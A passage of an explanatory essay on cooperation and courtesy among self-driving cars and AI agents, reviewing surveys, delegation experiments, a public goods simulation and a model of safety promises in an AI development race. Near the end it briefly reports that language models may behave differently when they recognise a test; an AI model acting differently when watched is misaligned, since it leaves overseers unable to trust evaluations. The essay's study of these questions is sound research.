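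*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) describes a commercial version of this policy, in which a fictional company called Edison programs its cars to be especially accommodating to other Edisons, partly to promote the brand. That could make courtesy profitable, but it would also favour large companies. By the formula in the table, a brand with 60% of the cars would average 2.2 points under this policy, and a brand with 20% would average 1.4, so buyers would have a reason to choose the biggest brand. If all the brands cooperated with one another, every car would average 3.

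### What buyers approve of and what they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys in the United States about an extreme case, a car that must either sacrifice its passengers or kill a larger number of pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on the number of lives at stake and averaged only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

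People's approval of cars that minimise casualties did not extend to buying them. In another survey, 259 participants imagined riding in the car with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In a further survey, participants were comfortable with other people's cars sacrificing their passengers, but gave such cars lower scores when choosing one to buy.

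Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring such sacrifices. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. If sales fell in that proportion, a law that forced both makers to sell prosocial cars would leave each with a profit of about 2 instead of 6, and both would earn more by selling selfish cars without the law.

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation requiring self-driving cars to minimise casualties could increase deaths by delaying the adoption of a safer technology. Suppose the cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and the requirement would prevent another ten. Delaying adoption by one year would then lead to as many deaths as the requirement would prevent in a thousand years.

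These answers are weak evidence about courtesy on ordinary roads. Nobody in the surveys bought a car, and a buyer unwilling to die for strangers might still accept a car that lets someone merge. Bonnefon and colleagues also say that public opinion was at an early stage and might change.

Surveys about less extreme risks have found more generosity. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans a range of everyday traffic situations, and participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. In the four experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), most participants programmed their car to save five pedestrians rather than the driver, though the choice depended on how likely each side was to be injured. In *Autonomous Vehicles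 Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) also found that people were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves in simulated dilemmas.

This is consistent with Bonnefon's main finding, because his participants also approved of sacrifice until they had to choose a car for themselves. A carmaker would want to know how much market share it loses for each second of travel time its cars give up, and surveys of moral choices don't measure that.

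### Programming a machine in advance

People may be more considerate when they program a machine than when they act directly. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, tested this in five experiments with 1,225 participants. According to Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, participants chose between running a car's air conditioning for comfort and leaving it off to help the environment. They cooperated more when they programmed the car beforehand than when they made each choice directly.

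The researchers think the difference arises because people who write a rule in advance focus less on the immediate reward and more on the wider consequences than people who decide in the moment. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract social dilemma without cars. It did not depend on participants' social values. In the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), Gratch says the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that acting through an intermediary could make people more selfish.

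Similar experiments have used a collective-risk game, in which a group must reach a funding target or its members may lose the money they have kept. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their moves to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents, which is the situation on a road. Participants also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) point to the problem of imprecise programming, which matters because a group that falls slightly short of its target can lose as badly as one that contributed almost nothing.

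De Melo's results suggest that owners might program their cars to drive more courteously than they would themselves. But participants also adjusted their programs in response to how others behaved, so owners who kept losing time to selfish cars might soon change the setting. As the researchers recognise, manufacturers and governments would share these decisions with owners. An engineer whose employer is losing customers has a stronger reason to make cars selfish than a volunteer in an experiment has when deciding about air conditioning.

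### Giving players control of AI helpers

Owners might also use machines to get cooperation from others without cooperating themselves. Hintze and Adami studied this in a simulated public goods game with 1,024 players in groups of five. Each player contributed with a certain probability, and players that earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, they checked which behaviour had survived. In some runs, AI agents replaced a share ρ of each player's neighbours.

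A player who contributes 1 token gets back r/5 tokens, where r is the number by which the game multiplies contributions. The player loses tokens by contributing if r is less than 5. If r is 3, for example, the player gets back 0.6 tokens and loses 0.4, no matter how many others contribute.

Hintze and Adami compared three policies for the AI agents:

- **Mandated cooperation:** the agents always contributed. Total contributions rose with the number of agents, but the players themselves contributed no more than before.
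- **Control by players:** each player decided how likely the agents around it were to contribute. Players made the agents contribute while continuing to defect themselves, because an agent's token brought them 0.6 and cost them nothing.
- **Imitation:** the agents copied the player. Players began to contribute at much lower values of r.

Imitation works because a player's choice now brings other contributions with it. In a group of k + 1 members, a player who contributes gets ρk neighbours to contribute as well, so it gets back r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1). This is at least the 1 token it gave if

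r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

In groups of five, a player gains by contributing only if contributions are multiplied by more than 5. That threshold falls to 2.5 if a quarter of the player's neighbours are imitators, and to about 1.7 if half are. In the first section's four-person game, contributions are multiplied by 1.6, so a player would gain by contributing if at least half of the other players were imitators.

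The players who exploited their helpers faced different incentives from de Melo's generous programmers, so the two results need not conflict. De Melo's participants programmed a machine that acted for them, and gave up their own comfort when it cooperated. In the simulation, the helper paid for its own contribution. Hintze and Adami compare the player to a driver who can program somebody else's car to let them in from a ramp. The simulated players also had no conscience, since the model selected them only for their earnings.

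Mandated cooperation could do worse on a road than it did here, because human drivers may push in more often if they know that self-driving cars have to yield.

The imitators had some unrealistic advantages. They copied the player's choice perfectly and at once, whereas a car can respond to a driver's rudeness only after seeing it, and may never meet that driver again. They also didn't have to earn anything to survive, so we can't conclude from the model that a company would profit from building them. A car should also imitate a driver only when that is safe, so it could refuse a courtesy but should not run a red light.

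In *Can AI make society less selfish?*, the university's announcement of the published study, Kish (2026) writes that the AI agents "override natural human greed", but the study had no human participants. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* reports that the researchers warn against applying the results directly to the real world.

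### Safety promises in a race between AI developers

Companies that develop AI face a similar choice when safety work slows them down. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two developers for a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions. An unsafe one moves faster, at speed s, but with probability p, a disaster destroys everything it has gained. If they finish together, they share the prize.

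The table shows average earnings per round when s is 1.5. The earnings include only the prize, which is much larger than the other payoffs, and are scaled so that a developer earns 1 when both developers are safe.

| Risk of disaster (p) | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

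When the risk is 20%, both developers do better if both take it than if both are safe. At 50%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 80%, a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe, averaging 0.5 rather than 0.45. In general, the dilemma occurs when the risk p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33% and 78% in this example.

Punishment in the model slows a developer down. If it applies to all unsafe work, it can stop developers from taking risks that would have benefited both of them. To avoid this, the regulator would need to know the risk of a new technology before people use it, which is hard.

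Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to make a mutual promise to be safe. Only a developer that breaks its promise is punished. Developers willing to promise work safely if their rival promises too, and otherwise race unsafely. A developer can thus take risks openly by refusing to promise, and whether this benefits it depends on how high the risk is. At 20%, two developers that refuse earn 1.2 each, more than they would by promising. At 50%, a developer that refuses ends up in an unsafe race and earns 0.75, while two that promise earn 1 each.

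Developers could still promise and cheat, so the promise needs a sanction behind it. Han and colleagues tested two:

- **Peer punishment:** the developer that kept its promise slows the violator, but also slows itself. In one setting, the violator's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher pulls ahead. In another, the punisher's speed falls to 0, and some cheats survive.
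- **Institutional punishment:** an outside body slows the violator, and no developer has to slow itself. A weaker penalty interferes less with worthwhile risks when it applies to everyone, but is less effective in the dilemma.

When promises were available, both kinds of punishment reduced unsafe work in the dilemma without suppressing it where the risk was low. Peer punishment works best when the punisher loses much less speed than the violator does. An institution doesn't have to meet that condition and avoids the temptation to leave punishment to others, but it needs the power to slow a company down, for example by suspending its permit.

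The model counts a disaster only as a loss to the developer that causes it. If harm to the public made the total loss ten times as large, two unsafe developers would do more good than two safe ones only if the risk were below about 3%, instead of 33%. Much of the risk-taking that the voluntary system protects could then be harmful.

The threat that makes developers promise is also dangerous, because it is a threat to race unsafely against anyone who refuses. Han and colleagues report similar safety in a variant where these developers stay safe without an agreement, but their appendix describes the variant inconsistently, so it is unclear how much depends on the threat. The model also assumes that someone always notices a broken promise, but a company can hide skipped safety tests more easily than a driver can hide pushing in.

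### Who sets the objective?

Hammond and colleagues argue in their 2025 report on multi-agent risks that changing agents' objectives helps little when independent, self-interested actors build the agents. A better formula for altruism doesn't change the makers' incentives. Loyalty to the owner doesn't help either, because an agent that does exactly what its owner wants will push ahead of others when its owner is in a hurry.

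The objection is weaker where companies already benefit from prosocial design. If a rule applies to every carmaker, or if courteous cars can recognise each other, a company needs to know how to build a courteous car that is hard to exploit, and research on objectives can help. A few large developers may also agree on a common standard more easily than millions of drivers would.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Tilli, suggests testing agents for separate properties instead of observing them in more prisoner's dilemmas. The properties include altruism, how easily others can exploit the agent, and how far it upholds established norms by sanctioning those who break them. Researchers would study how each property affects groups of agents, and regulators could use the results to decide what to require.

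Tilli doesn't assume altruism is always desirable, because its effects depend on the agent's other properties and on where it works. She also accepts that companies have strong financial reasons to build some properties into agents and that regulators may have little chance of stopping them. For those properties, she would focus on reducing the risks once such agents are in use.

Tilli notes that language models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that tests of agents trained to be helpful and harmless may be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes. A user's prompt may also override a developer's cooperative default, since the recent models that defected in CoopEval had been told to maximise their own points.

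Cars may be easier to check. Schwarting's method estimates a driver's orientation from movements alone, so a regulator could apply it to recordings of a company's cars in ordinary traffic, without access to their software or a staged test. The regulator would have to allow for circumstances, because a car whose lane is ending will look competitive whatever its settings. It would also have to decide who may change those settings, because Schwarting and colleagues suggest that users could choose the angle, or that the car could become more competitive when it merges.
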